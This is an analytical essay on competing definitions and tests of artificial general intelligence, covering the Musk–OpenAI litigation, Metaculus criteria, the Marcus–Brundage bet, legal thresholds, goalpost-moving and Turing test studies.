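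In a later complaint, reproduced in HackerNoon's *Musk Challenges Legality of OpenAI's Microsoft Deal*, Musk went further and asked the court to declare the licence void. If the licence was valid, he wanted a ruling that GPT-4, two of its variants and OpenAI's other next-generation models were AGI. OpenAI denied that they were, so it was arguing in court that its models fell short of its own goal while telling the public how capable they were.

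GPT-4 was a weak candidate under the contract's wording. It could draft an email or explain a tax rule but could not reliably complete a day's work by itself, so it was neither "highly autonomous" nor better than people at most paid work. Musk would have had a stronger case with a model from 2026, but by then his lawyers were focusing on other claims.

When the case came to trial in Oakland in spring 2026, the jury did not have to decide anything about AGI. According to WSOC-TV's *Musk, OpenAI lawyers begin closing arguments in landmark trial*, jurors first had to decide whether Musk had sued in time. If he had, they would then decide whether OpenAI had broken a charitable trust, whether it and its leaders had unjustly enriched themselves, and whether Microsoft had helped with the breach of trust. The judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, also told the lawyers that the trial was not about the safety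 risks of AI.

Musk defined AGI under oath as the point when AI becomes "as smart as any human" and said that "we are getting close to that point", according to AP's *Worries about AI’s risks to humanity loom over the trial* (2026). He expected AI to be smarter than any human as soon as 2027. His testimony is hard to reconcile with his 2024 claim that GPT-4 was already AGI. The difference between the contract's definition, which is about work, and his own, which is about being smart, doesn't explain the conflict, because GPT-4 met neither.

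On 18 May the nine jurors took less than two hours to find that Musk had filed too late. AP's *Federal court rejects Elon Musk’s claims against OpenAI* (2026) reports that their verdict was advisory, but Gonzalez Rogers adopted it and dismissed his claims, and his lawyer said he would appeal. The jurors did not rule on the merits of the case, according to Gulf News' *Statute of limitations* (2026), so the verdict decided nothing about AGI. Lawyers quoted by Gulf News thought Musk had little chance of overturning it. Even if he succeeds, the licence he wanted the court to interpret no longer depends on AGI.

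### The Metaculus question on "weakly general AI"

Metaculus, a website where people forecast future events, has avoided relying on anyone's opinion of what AGI means. In 2020 it opened a question on when developers would announce the first "weakly general" AI. To qualify, a single system must do four things:

1. Reliably pass a text-only Turing test of the kind that would win the silver Loebner Prize. This was a prize for a program that could convince judges in a typed conversation that it was human, and nobody ever won it.
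2. Score at least 90% on a hard set of Winograd schemas, which are puzzles about pronouns. For example, if a trophy doesn't fit in a suitcase because "it" is too big, the system must work out that "it" is the trophy.
3. Reach the 75th percentile of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American university entrance exam, by looking at images of the pages. Its training data must include fewer than ten SAT exams.
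4. Learn the old Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen and explore all 24 rooms, with less than 100 hours of play.

The system must also be integrated enough to explain its answers or describe what it is doing in the game, so four separate programs sharing one menu would not qualify.

Today's best models appear to have most of the abilities these criteria require. In 2023, GPT-4 scored 87.5% on WinoGrande, a large set of Winograd schemas, and far above the 75th percentile on SAT mathematics. Newer models would very probably pass the 90% mark on WinoGrande, although developers seldom report results on it any more. *Montezuma's Revenge* was very hard for older game-playing programs because the player goes a long time without a reward. GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 and GPT-5.6 Sol's completion of a Pokémon game suggest that a current model could probably explore the rooms, but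 neither result tests this directly.

The Turing test is the main obstacle to settling the question. GPT-4.5 did well in five-minute conversations, but Loebner Prize judges had longer and were trying to expose the machine. That contest last ran in 2019, so someone would have to run a comparable one. The developer would also have to let its model pretend to be human, which most commercial chatbots will not do by default.

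A different problem with the SAT criterion is its limit on training data, which was meant to ensure that the system could do mathematics rather than remember answers. Training data drawn from much of the internet almost certainly includes more than ten SAT exams, and a developer could not easily prove otherwise. A strict reading could therefore exclude even a model that solves research problems in mathematics. Metaculus's administrators could read the criterion more loosely, but then the question would depend on their judgement after all.

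In August 2025 the median forecast for the question was April 2027, and by July 2026 it was August 2028. The median wait had grown from 20 months to 25, even though AI had improved greatly. The wording of the question probably explains much of the change, though some forecasters may also have become more pessimistic about AI. Suppose a suitable system already exists and each month there is a 3% chance that somebody runs all the tests and persuades Metaculus to accept the results. The median date would then be 23 months away, and it would still be 23 months away after another month without an accepted result.

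Readers could therefore be badly misled if they take the 2028 date as a forecast of when AI will become weakly general. The question's exact criteria made it look easy to settle, but they depend on a discontinued contest and on training records that companies keep secret.

### The Marcus and Brundage bet

In December 2024 Gary Marcus bet against Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, on what AI would be able to do by the end of 2027. They listed ten tasks. If a panel of judges decides that AI can do at least eight, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity that Brundage chooses. Otherwise, Brundage will give $20,000 to a charity that Marcus chooses.

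These are generous odds for Marcus. To justify the bet on financial grounds alone, Brundage has to be about 91% sure of winning (20,000 divided by 22,000). People also bet publicly to show that they take their predictions seriously, so his actual confidence may have been lower.

The judges have not yet ruled on any task. The assessments in the last column are estimates based on results available by late 2026.

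| Task | What AI must do | Plausibly done? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Films | Follow a new film's plot, twists and jokes, and summarise it without spoilers or inventions | Probably, but "know when to laugh" is hard to test |
| 2. Novels | Answer questions about a new novel that go beyond its literal text | Probably |
| 3. Biographies | Write engaging short biographies and obituaries without invented facts | Probably, if it can check sources |
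| 4. Video games | Learn almost any new game within minutes or hours, and solve original puzzles in it | Probably for simple games; less clear for fast, complex ones |
| 5. Legal briefs | Write persuasive briefs without inventing cases | Probably with a legal database, though courts have caught many AI-written briefs with false citations |
| 6. Software | Reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code for a non-expert | Arguable |
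| 7. Books | Write Pulitzer-calibre fiction and non-fiction, almost unaided | No good evidence |
| 8. Screenplays | Write Oscar-calibre screenplays, almost unaided | No good evidence |
| 9. Science | Make paradigm-shifting, Nobel-calibre discoveries, almost unaided | Arguable |
| 10. Proofs | Turn arbitrary written proofs into a form that a computer can check | Probably |

On this count, AI can plausibly do six of the ten tasks, and two more are arguable. Brundage needs eight to win, so he would need both of the arguable ones to win today. Even if AI can do all seven practical tasks, it must also succeed at books, screenplays or science.

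Brundage's best chance is in science. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is certainly at the level of the highest prizes in mathematics. But Alpöge chose the direction, which is more than "little or no human involvement", and the proof is hard to call paradigm-shifting if, as Tao thinks, mathematicians have learned almost nothing from it. Brundage could argue that another year is enough time for AI to make a comparable discovery without an expert guiding it.

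Whether an AI passes the software task depends on what "bug-free" and "reliably" mean. Claude wrote millions of lines of Lean for the Riemann proof, and the checkers accepted them. Ordinary software has no such checker, and large programs by good human programmers nearly always contain bugs. Hardly any human team would pass if "bug-free" means that nobody can find a fault, but AI may already pass on some projects if it means that the customer finds none in normal use. "Reliably" also leaves open how many projects out of a hundred have to succeed.

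Requiring a real Pulitzer or Nobel Prize would have made Marcus and Brundage's criteria easier to check, but worse. The prize committees might refuse to consider a machine, and Nobel committees often wait decades to recognise a discovery, so AI could do the work and still miss the deadline at the end of 2027. "Pulitzer-calibre" is closer to what the two men disagree about, but it is vaguer, so they need judges who can assess a novel without favouring either side.

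### Settlement by a panel

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, has a question about when most members of its expert panel will agree that AGI exists. The answer depends almost entirely on the panel's judgement, so a discontinued contest can't delay it. If AI systems were doing nearly all office work in 2035, the panel could take that into account even though nobody had written a test for it in 2026.

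A forecast of when most experts will agree that AGI has arrived is a forecast about experts as well as AI. If Agüera y Arcas, who thinks AGI arrived years ago, expected most other experts to disagree until 2040, his correct answer to the Institute's question would be 2040. A sceptic who expected colleagues to declare AGI too early would give a date earlier than when he thought it would arrive.

The result can also change because the panel's membership changes, even if AI does not. Suppose a panel has 100 members, of whom 48 believe AGI exists. If five doubters leave and five believers from AI companies replace them, the number of believers rises to 53 and the question resolves. Keeping the same members would prevent this, but over several decades some will retire or die. The Institute could reduce the problem by publishing how members with different backgrounds voted and by asking members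 for their reasons.

The panel planned for Microsoft and OpenAI would have faced a harder version of this problem because its members' votes would have moved billions of dollars. The Institute's panellists have much less reason to distort their answers. They can also disagree for years, while two companies in a dispute need a decision.

### Definitions in official texts

Governments also use these terms, sometimes in documents that don't need an exact threshold. Donald Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026. The voluntary accord covers internal controls and outside auditors. A company can hire an auditor without deciding whether any of its systems is superintelligent, so the vague term does little harm there. If a legal duty began only when a system became superintelligent, companies would need to know the exact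 threshold.

A bill that senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025 defines artificial superintelligence as AI that can work autonomously for long periods in open-ended environments, matches or exceeds human cognitive performance in most domains, and could potentially modify itself in ways that escape human control. This threshold is surprisingly low because the AI only has to match human performance. A system no better than people at most cognitive tasks could qualify if it met the other two conditions, though most researchers would call it AGI.

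Legislators who need a definition that companies can apply before they finish a model have mostly based it on computing power. In guidelines from July 2025, the European Commission treats an AI model as "general-purpose" if its developer used more than 10^23 calculations to train it and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. Training GPT-3, a language model from 2020, took about three times that many, so it counts as general-purpose, although it would fail nearly every definition of AGI. The Commission calls the criterion indicative and allows exceptions, so someone still has to judge how wide a model's range of tasks is. For example, a model that can only transcribe speech is not general-purpose, even if its training used more than 10^23 calculations.

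California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, also from 2025, defines a "frontier model" as one trained with more than 10^26 calculations. A developer can count calculations during training, which makes this one of the easiest thresholds to apply. But the count doesn't measure what the model can do. If engineers learn to train equally capable models with a tenth of the calculations, a model that would have needed 5 × 10^26 will need only 5 × 10^25 and fall outside the definition, though it is just as dangerous. The Act therefore requires California's Department of Technology to review the definitions every year and recommend changes.

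## Moving the goalposts

Marcus and Brundage wrote down ten tasks in 2024, so neither can add to the list now. Most people who argue about AGI have made no such commitment. Enthusiasts accuse sceptics of inventing a harder test whenever AI passes the last one, and sceptics accuse companies of weakening the definition until their products fit it.

### Three kinds of disagreement

To move the goalposts is to change the criterion for success after learning or guessing the result. The charge against sceptics is that the same person who set a criterion for calling a machine intelligent changed it to withhold the label after a system met it. Similarly, a father moves the goalposts if he promises his daughter a dog for walking the neighbour's dog every day for a month, then tells her after she has done it that she must also save £500 for the vet.

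People don't move the goalposts by rejecting a criterion they never accepted. Many disputes about AGI are between people who always had different criteria. When LeCun told Musk that a superintelligence should be able to learn to drive, he was repeating a test he had used in 2024, so Musk could criticize the test but couldn't call it new. Such disputes are easy to mistake for goalpost-moving because the accusation is often about what "we" used to believe. If one expert praised chess as a test of intelligence in 1960 and another dismissed it in 2000, neither of them changed their mind.

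A company also moves the goalposts if it lowers a criterion so that its product qualifies, as the daughter would if she stopped after three weeks and called that practically a month. Huang came close to this in March, when he accepted Fridman's test of building a billion-dollar company but added that the company did not have to stay that valuable.

### Chess and the AI effect

Around 1970 the computer scientist Larry Tesler said that "Intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet." People usually misquote him as saying "artificial intelligence", a mistake he corrects in his CV. He was talking about people who define humanity partly by its intelligence, and who therefore conclude that anything a machine or an animal can do must be something other than intelligence. Others later called this tendency the AI effect.

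The historian Pamela McCorduck described a related pattern in *Machines Who Think* (2004). Once an AI technique works, it moves into another field, leaving AI researchers with only the unsolved problems. Software that reads printed text, for example, began as AI research and is now an office tool. This may only affect which field gets the credit. A programmer can call text recognition ordinary software and still consider it a real step towards machine intelligence. Tesler's rule is more serious because, taken literally, it means that no machine could count as intelligent, whatever it did.

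Chess is the standard example. In 1958 the AI pioneers Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon wrote that anyone who built a successful chess machine would seem to have reached the core of human intellectual effort. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter guessed that no program that only played chess would ever be able to beat everyone. He thought a program that could beat everyone would have general intelligence, and might turn down a game because it was bored with chess and would rather talk about poetry.

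Deep Blue examined up to about 200 million chess positions a second but could not hold a conversation. In 1996, after it beat world champion Garry Kasparov in one game, Hofstadter told the *New York Times* that he used to think chess required thought and now realised that it didn't. He compared playing chess without thinking to flying without flapping wings. Deep Blue won a match against Kasparov the next year.

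Hofstadter kept the same criterion for intelligence after Deep Blue beat the world chess champion. His 1979 book lists abilities he considered essential to intelligence, such as responding flexibly to situations and making sense of ambiguous messages. He had wrongly expected that only a system with these abilities could beat the champion. Deep Blue won without them, so he could deny that it was intelligent without changing his criterion. Someone who had defined intelligence as the ability to beat the world champion would have had to call Deep Blue intelligent or admit to changing the definition.

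Hofstadter has also criticised other people for the AI effect. According to Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence*, he argues that they dismiss a skill as mechanical once machines have it, so that they can keep seeing humans as special. The article presents the idea of AGI as a result of this habit. That doesn't fit the term's history very well, because the group that popularised it wanted a name for the field's original ambition, which was much broader than chess.

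### The Turing test

In 1950 Alan Turing proposed replacing the question "Can machines think?" with a game in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. He predicted that by about 2000 an average judge would have no more than a 70% chance of choosing correctly after five minutes.

The cognitive scientists Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen have run the most careful modern versions of the Turing test. In *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (2023), each judge talked to one partner and decided whether it was human. In their 2025 experiment, each judge talked to a person and a machine at the same time for five minutes and then had to decide which was the person, as in Turing's original game. The 284 participants were students and people who took part online. The researchers told some of the models to play a shy young person who knew a lot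 about internet culture and used slang.

| Partner | Judged human in 2023 | Chosen over a real person in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| ELIZA, a simple program from the 1960s | 22% | 23% |
| GPT-3.5 | 20% | Not tested |
| GPT-4, with its best prompt | 49.7% | Not tested |
| GPT-4o, without the persona | Not tested | 21% |
| Llama 3.1, with the persona | Not tested | 56% |
| GPT-4.5, without the persona | Not tested | 36% |
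| GPT-4.5, with the persona | Not tested | 73% |
| Real people | 66% | 27% when the rival was GPT-4.5 with the persona |

In the 2025 version of the Turing test, a machine that judges can't tell from a person should be picked as the human half the time. GPT-4.5 scored well above 50%, and Llama 3.1's score was not significantly different from 50%. *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026) reports that three AI systems reached at least 50% with suitable prompts.

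The results for ELIZA show that researchers had good reason to raise the pass mark from Turing's 30% to 50%. ELIZA works mostly by turning the user's sentences into questions, yet it fooled more than a fifth of judges. In 2014 a chatbot called Eugene Goostman fooled about a third of judges at an event in London by posing as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, whose age and poor English excused its mistakes. It exceeded Turing's figure, but it could not have done a job such as answering letters.

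The 2025 results have a similar weakness. GPT-4.5 won twice as often with the persona as without it, although the persona made it more convincing, not more intelligent. In the 2023 test, judges said they relied mainly on linguistic style (35%) and on social and emotional traits (27%), so a model could fail because it was too polite or too knowledgeable. Turing foresaw part of this problem, since the machine in his sample conversation takes about thirty seconds to add two five-digit numbers and gets the answer wrong.

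Jones and Bergen treat the Turing test mainly as a measure of imitation and deception, and their results led them to question how well it measures intelligence. Their result refutes the claim that no machine could pass for a person in a five-minute conversation, but it is much weaker evidence that a machine could pass for a colleague over a month.

### The argument that AGI is already here

Agüera y Arcas and Norvig argued in *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* (2023) that language models had crossed the important threshold, generality. A narrow system does a fixed set of tasks that its engineers chose, whereas a language model handles nearly any topic, many kinds of task, dozens of languages, and images as well as text. It can also learn tasks its designers never thought of from a description or a few examples in the prompt. They compared these models to ENIAC, the 1945 machine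 that people now regard as the first general-purpose electronic computer even though it was slow and unreliable.

In "Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here" (2023), Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued that fixing every flaw in AI models, including the flaws people share, would require a superintelligence. They attributed the reluctance to use the term AGI to doubts about the tests, loyalty to other theories of AI, a wish to see humans as special, and worries about AGI's effect on the economy. They considered the doubts about tests partly justified, because a person who passes a law exam can usually do many related things, while a model may have been tuned to that type of question. They therefore agreed that models which passed such exams were not ready to practise law.

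Agüera y Arcas and Norvig claimed that models were competent at almost any measurable information task that people could do and put into words. Marcus and Ernest Davis replied within about a week in *Reports of the birth of AGI are greatly exaggerated* (2023). Their counterexamples included writing a biography without inventing facts and playing chess at grandmaster level without illegal moves. These were good objections to the claim of competence in 2023, but they didn't show that the models were narrow, because a system can be unreliable at a huge range of tasks.

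Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks made a newer version of the argument in *Nature* in February 2026, in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (Leon Bergen is not the Bergen who ran the Turing tests.) Their argument has roughly these steps:

1. A system has general intelligence if it can do almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can do. This requires both breadth and real skill.
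2. It does not have to be perfect, know everything, work like a brain or surpass people, because no individual person meets all of those conditions.
3. People judge one another's intelligence from conversation and problem-solving, without looking inside anyone's head, and should judge AI in the same way.
4. Current language models pass the Turing test, win gold medals at olympiads and solve doctoral-level problems in several fields.
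5. They therefore have general intelligence.

According to Johnson's account for the University of California, the four researchers sort the evidence into tiers. The lowest is adequate conversation, the next is expert performance, and the highest is revolutionary discoveries. They think language models have reached the expert tier, and that requiring the highest would be unfair because few people reach it. They accept that any exact threshold is arbitrary, but think people can recognise clear cases without one.

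### Objections and replies

The four researchers answered several objections in the article, and philosophers replied in the comments under Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*.

| Objection to calling the models generally intelligent | Reply in *Nature* | Response on Daily Nous |
|---|---|---|
| They have no body | Stephen Hawking communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech | The article defines general intelligence by what humans can do, and some of that involves controlling a body (Daniel Story) |
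| They don't set their own goals | The Oracle of Delphi spoke only when someone asked a question | General intelligence may require forming new goals in new situations (Will Conner) |
| They need far more data than a child | A chess master who needed ten years to get there plays as well as one who needed a year | The gap suggests that a child learns in a different way (Elisa Freschi) |
| They invent facts | People have false memories and state them confidently | A professor can usually say where their own knowledge is thin (another commenter) |

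The reply about bodies is convincing to anyone who accepts a definition limited to mental work. The reply about the Oracle works for intelligence in the ordinary sense, but the Oracle would not meet the definition in OpenAI's charter, which requires "highly autonomous systems". The chess comparison works only if intelligence means present skill, which Chollet denies. The critics have the better argument on invented facts, since knowing when to ask for help is one of the abilities that Morris and colleagues require.

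Conner also accused the researchers of switching between "intelligence" and "general intelligence". *Turing cycles* (2026) similarly objects that they slip from general intelligence to AGI. Language models could have general intelligence in some ordinary sense without meeting any of the definitions of AGI.

The philosopher Tim Maudlin argued against inferring intelligence from behaviour. In principle, a program could pass the Turing test by looking up each reply in a huge table that its makers had filled in beforehand, and nobody would call the table intelligent. Such a table could never exist, because there are about 10^429 possible messages of just 300 characters using 26 letters and a space, while the observable universe contains about 10^80 atoms. Maudlin replies that the size doesn't matter, because the example shows that being intelligent is different from giving good answers.

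If a lookup table that gives intelligent answers without being intelligent is a real counterexample, then behaviour can't define intelligence. But behaviour can still be evidence of intelligence, because such a table would be impossibly large. Anything that passes a long, open-ended test in the real world must be doing something cleverer than looking up answers.

Maudlin also thinks it is reasonable to treat people and machines differently. If a person gives a good answer without a phone, we know roughly what kind of brain produced it. Suppose 98% of people who win an olympiad medal could also learn a simple office job in a week. A medal would then be excellent evidence that a person could learn the job, but much weaker evidence that a machine could, because machines don't have the same mixture of abilities as people. Chen and colleagues can still reply that testers should try the machine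 in the office job. They would then need evidence about projects that last for weeks, where Todd and others think the models fall short.

Quattrociocchi and colleagues argued in their own reply that very different processes can produce the same behaviour. In one experiment they cite, people and language models rated the reliability of news sources. Their verdicts often matched, but when the evidence was thin or mixed, the people hedged or withheld judgement while the models still gave confident answers. This is a real weakness, but because it shows up in behaviour, a test that scored confidence as well as verdicts would detect it, without anyone having to decide what goes on inside the model. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig had recommended this approach. They rejected demands that an AGI work in a certain way, and said that if passing a test was not enough, "the test should be amended".

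Quattrociocchi and colleagues also discounted AI proofs of open mathematical problems because these mostly recombined known techniques and some of the problems were obscure. The Riemann hypothesis is well known, so their objection about obscurity is weaker than it was in the spring. Their point about dependence on people is harder to dismiss because Alpöge chose the direction of the proof.

### Have companies lowered the standard?

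Marcus denies moving the goalposts. In May 2023 he defined AGI as any flexible, general intelligence that is roughly as resourceful and reliable as human intelligence, or more so. He writes in *The Five Stages of AGI Grief* that Ben Goertzel and Shane Legg approved the wording. He says others have loosened the term by defining it in terms of paid work or profits, fitting it to whatever current models can do, or writing about AGI without defining it.

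The profit threshold in the agreement between Microsoft and OpenAI is his best example, since it had nothing to do with cognition. His complaint about OpenAI's charter is weaker. The charter's definition, based on economically valuable work, dates from 2018, but he treats it as a departure from AI that is "generally smarter than humans", a phrase he quotes from OpenAI in February 2023. It is also unfair to say that Agüera y Arcas and Norvig redefined AGI to fit current products. They relied almost entirely on "general", the word that Legg and Goertzel's circle chose to distinguish their aim from narrow AI.

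Quattrociocchi and colleagues, who include Marcus, also appeal to the original meaning of AGI and cite Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence. That definition supports their emphasis on a wide range of environments but not their objection to judging by behaviour, because Legg and Hutter's formula depends only on the rewards an agent earns, not on how the agent works. The definition also has no threshold that anyone could have lowered.

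Marcus's own definition has been easier to keep because it doesn't specify how much flexibility or reliability is enough. To his credit, he and Davis also proposed concrete tasks at about the same time. Three of them, on films, novels and proofs, reappeared in the bet with Brundage, and AI can plausibly do them by late 2026. Another was cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen. If a robot learns to do that and Marcus then asks for something else, his critics will have a much better case that he is moving the goalposts.

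Some executives have stopped using the term "AGI" instead of redefining it. Gizmodo's *Will 2026 Be the Year That the AI Industry Stops Crowing* (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has "always disliked" the term and that its president, Daniela Amodei, calls it outdated. Gizmodo suspects that the companies are retreating from AGI because language models can't achieve it, but that is a guess about motives, and Brockman and Huang were making claims about AGI again by September. Still, a company that drops a goal after raising money to reach it makes it harder to judge whether it succeeded.

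### When a criterion should change

Revising a criterion in response to a result is often right, but it depends on whether the criterion was a definition or only evidence. For example, a doctor who learns that a blood test gives false alarms should stop relying on it, and doing so doesn't change the definition of the disease.

Suppose that of 100,000 programs, 1,000 are generally intelligent. If 900 of those pass a test and only 99 of the others do, a program that passes has a 90% chance of being intelligent. If engineers then find a shortcut that lets half of the others (49,500) pass, that chance falls below 2%. The test is now nearly useless, even though the definition of "intelligent" hasn't changed.

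In 2003 a student, Pritika Sanghi, and her supervisor, David Dowe, wrote a program to take IQ tests. It had about 960 lines of code and a list of some 25,000 words. It recognised a few common types of question, such as finding the next number in 3, 6, 12, 24, and guessed the rest. It scored above the human average on some of the tests. IQ tests work for people because someone who is good at number sequences is usually good at other things too, but the program could do nothing else.

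The same reasoning can easily become circular. A sceptic might say that a test is worthless because an unintelligent machine passed it, when the only reason for calling it unintelligent is that it is a machine. To justify a revision, the sceptic has to name an ability the old test was supposed to show and demonstrate separately that the system lacks it. The new criterion should also be one that ordinary people can meet, and the sceptic should state it before seeing how the next system does. Even then, the sceptic should admit that the old prediction was wrong, as Hofstadter did.

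By these standards, dropping chess as a test of general intelligence was justified. Deep Blue could not hold a conversation or learn draughts by itself, so it clearly lacked general intelligence. People had been calling for such abilities long before it beat Kasparov in 1997.

The persona and ELIZA's results are good reasons not to treat passing a five-minute Turing test as proof of general intelligence. Longer conversations with judges who know how to expose a machine would be a reasonable replacement, and nearly every adult could pass for human in them. It would be unreasonable to conclude that no conversation could ever count. Philosophers such as Maudlin think behaviour alone can never be enough, but critics have held that view for decades, so they have not moved the goalposts.

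ARC-AGI has changed most often, with three versions since 2019, but Chollet's definition of intelligence as efficient learning has stayed the same. The second version blocked brute-force search as a shortcut, and ARC Prize said in advance that a perfect score on the third would not prove AGI. Chollet can answer the charge that the series of tests is endless because he has set a practical threshold. If his team tries for years to design a fourth version that is easier for people than for AI, and fails, he should concede that AI has reached AGI.

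*Scientific American* reports another version of the charge, from a friend of the writer, who said that most people in 1995 would call today's AI humanlike or even superhuman if they could see it. He is probably right about their first reaction. But they would be judging it as they judged people, and would assume that something able to write a will and explain quantum physics could also be trusted to run an office for a month. If they tried that and it went badly, they might withdraw the label for a reason they would have accepted before they saw the AI.

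### Dropping the term or testing it better

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former member of OpenAI's board, thinks it is time to stop talking about AGI. She calls it a "fuzzy cloud" of related ideas. The fuzziness did little harm when every AI system was narrow, because all the definitions pointed in the same direction. If AI had then improved evenly, it would have met them all at about the same time. Instead, its abilities are so uneven that it meets some definitions and falls far short of others, so people who use the term may be talking about completely different systems.

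Toner recommends that speakers name the specific change they expect to matter. Someone who expects research to accelerate rapidly could refer to fully automated AI R&D. Someone who expects mass unemployment could refer to AI as adaptable as people, and someone worried that AI could do without humans could refer to AI that can keep itself supplied with energy and chips. These milestones still need thresholds, as the dispute over Anthropic's automation index shows, but each has a clear reason for its place on the scale. Toner also suggested using "superintelligence" for AI far beyond today's, since such AI was still distant enough for the term to be useful, though Musk's announcement in November suggests that it may not stay useful for long.

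The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AGI is not a milestone* (2025) that no level of capability will suddenly change the economy, because businesses take years or decades to reorganise around a new technology. People could see at once that the first atomic bomb had worked, but a company could build a system that meets some definition of AGI without anyone outside noticing a difference. If they are right, Quattrociocchi and colleagues should not use AI's small economic effects so far as evidence against general intelligence, since slow adoption could explain them just as well. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is weakest for AI research, where a developer can start using a better model on the day it finishes training.

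Blili-Hamelin and colleagues (2025), in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, object to AGI as a goal for scientists. They describe six traps, including the illusion that researchers share a goal, and "generality debt", or putting off hard decisions about what a system is for by promising that it will do everything. They want more specific and more varied goals, and more people involved in choosing them. A team that set out to predict floods, for example, would know whom to consult and when it had succeeded. If the field needs a shared goal, they suggest supporting and benefiting human beings, which is a better aim than AGI but even harder to test.

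The best reason to keep a single threshold is that companies will keep claiming to have reached AGI, and the public needs a way to check. In *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence* (2026), the AI researcher and entrepreneur Andrew Ng worries that students are avoiding whole fields of study because they expect AGI soon, while companies justify their forecasts with a much lower standard than the public has in mind. He proposes a "Turing-AGI Test", in which a judge designs several days of work that a person could do at a computer, such as training for a call centre and then taking calls, with feedback along the way. The AI passes if it does the work as well as a skilled person.

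Developers can't tune a model to the task, as they can with a fixed benchmark, because nobody knows the task in advance. The test also covers learning on the job, which most benchmarks leave out. But Ng does not say how many jobs the AI has to do. A system that can do 90% of such jobs would have a 90% chance of passing a single random trial, but only a 35% chance of passing ten in a row. A judge who can set any task could also keep looking for one the AI fails. To prevent both problems, the organisers would have to fix the number of jobs and the pass mark before the test, and draw the jobs at random from a list that skilled people had already shown they could do.
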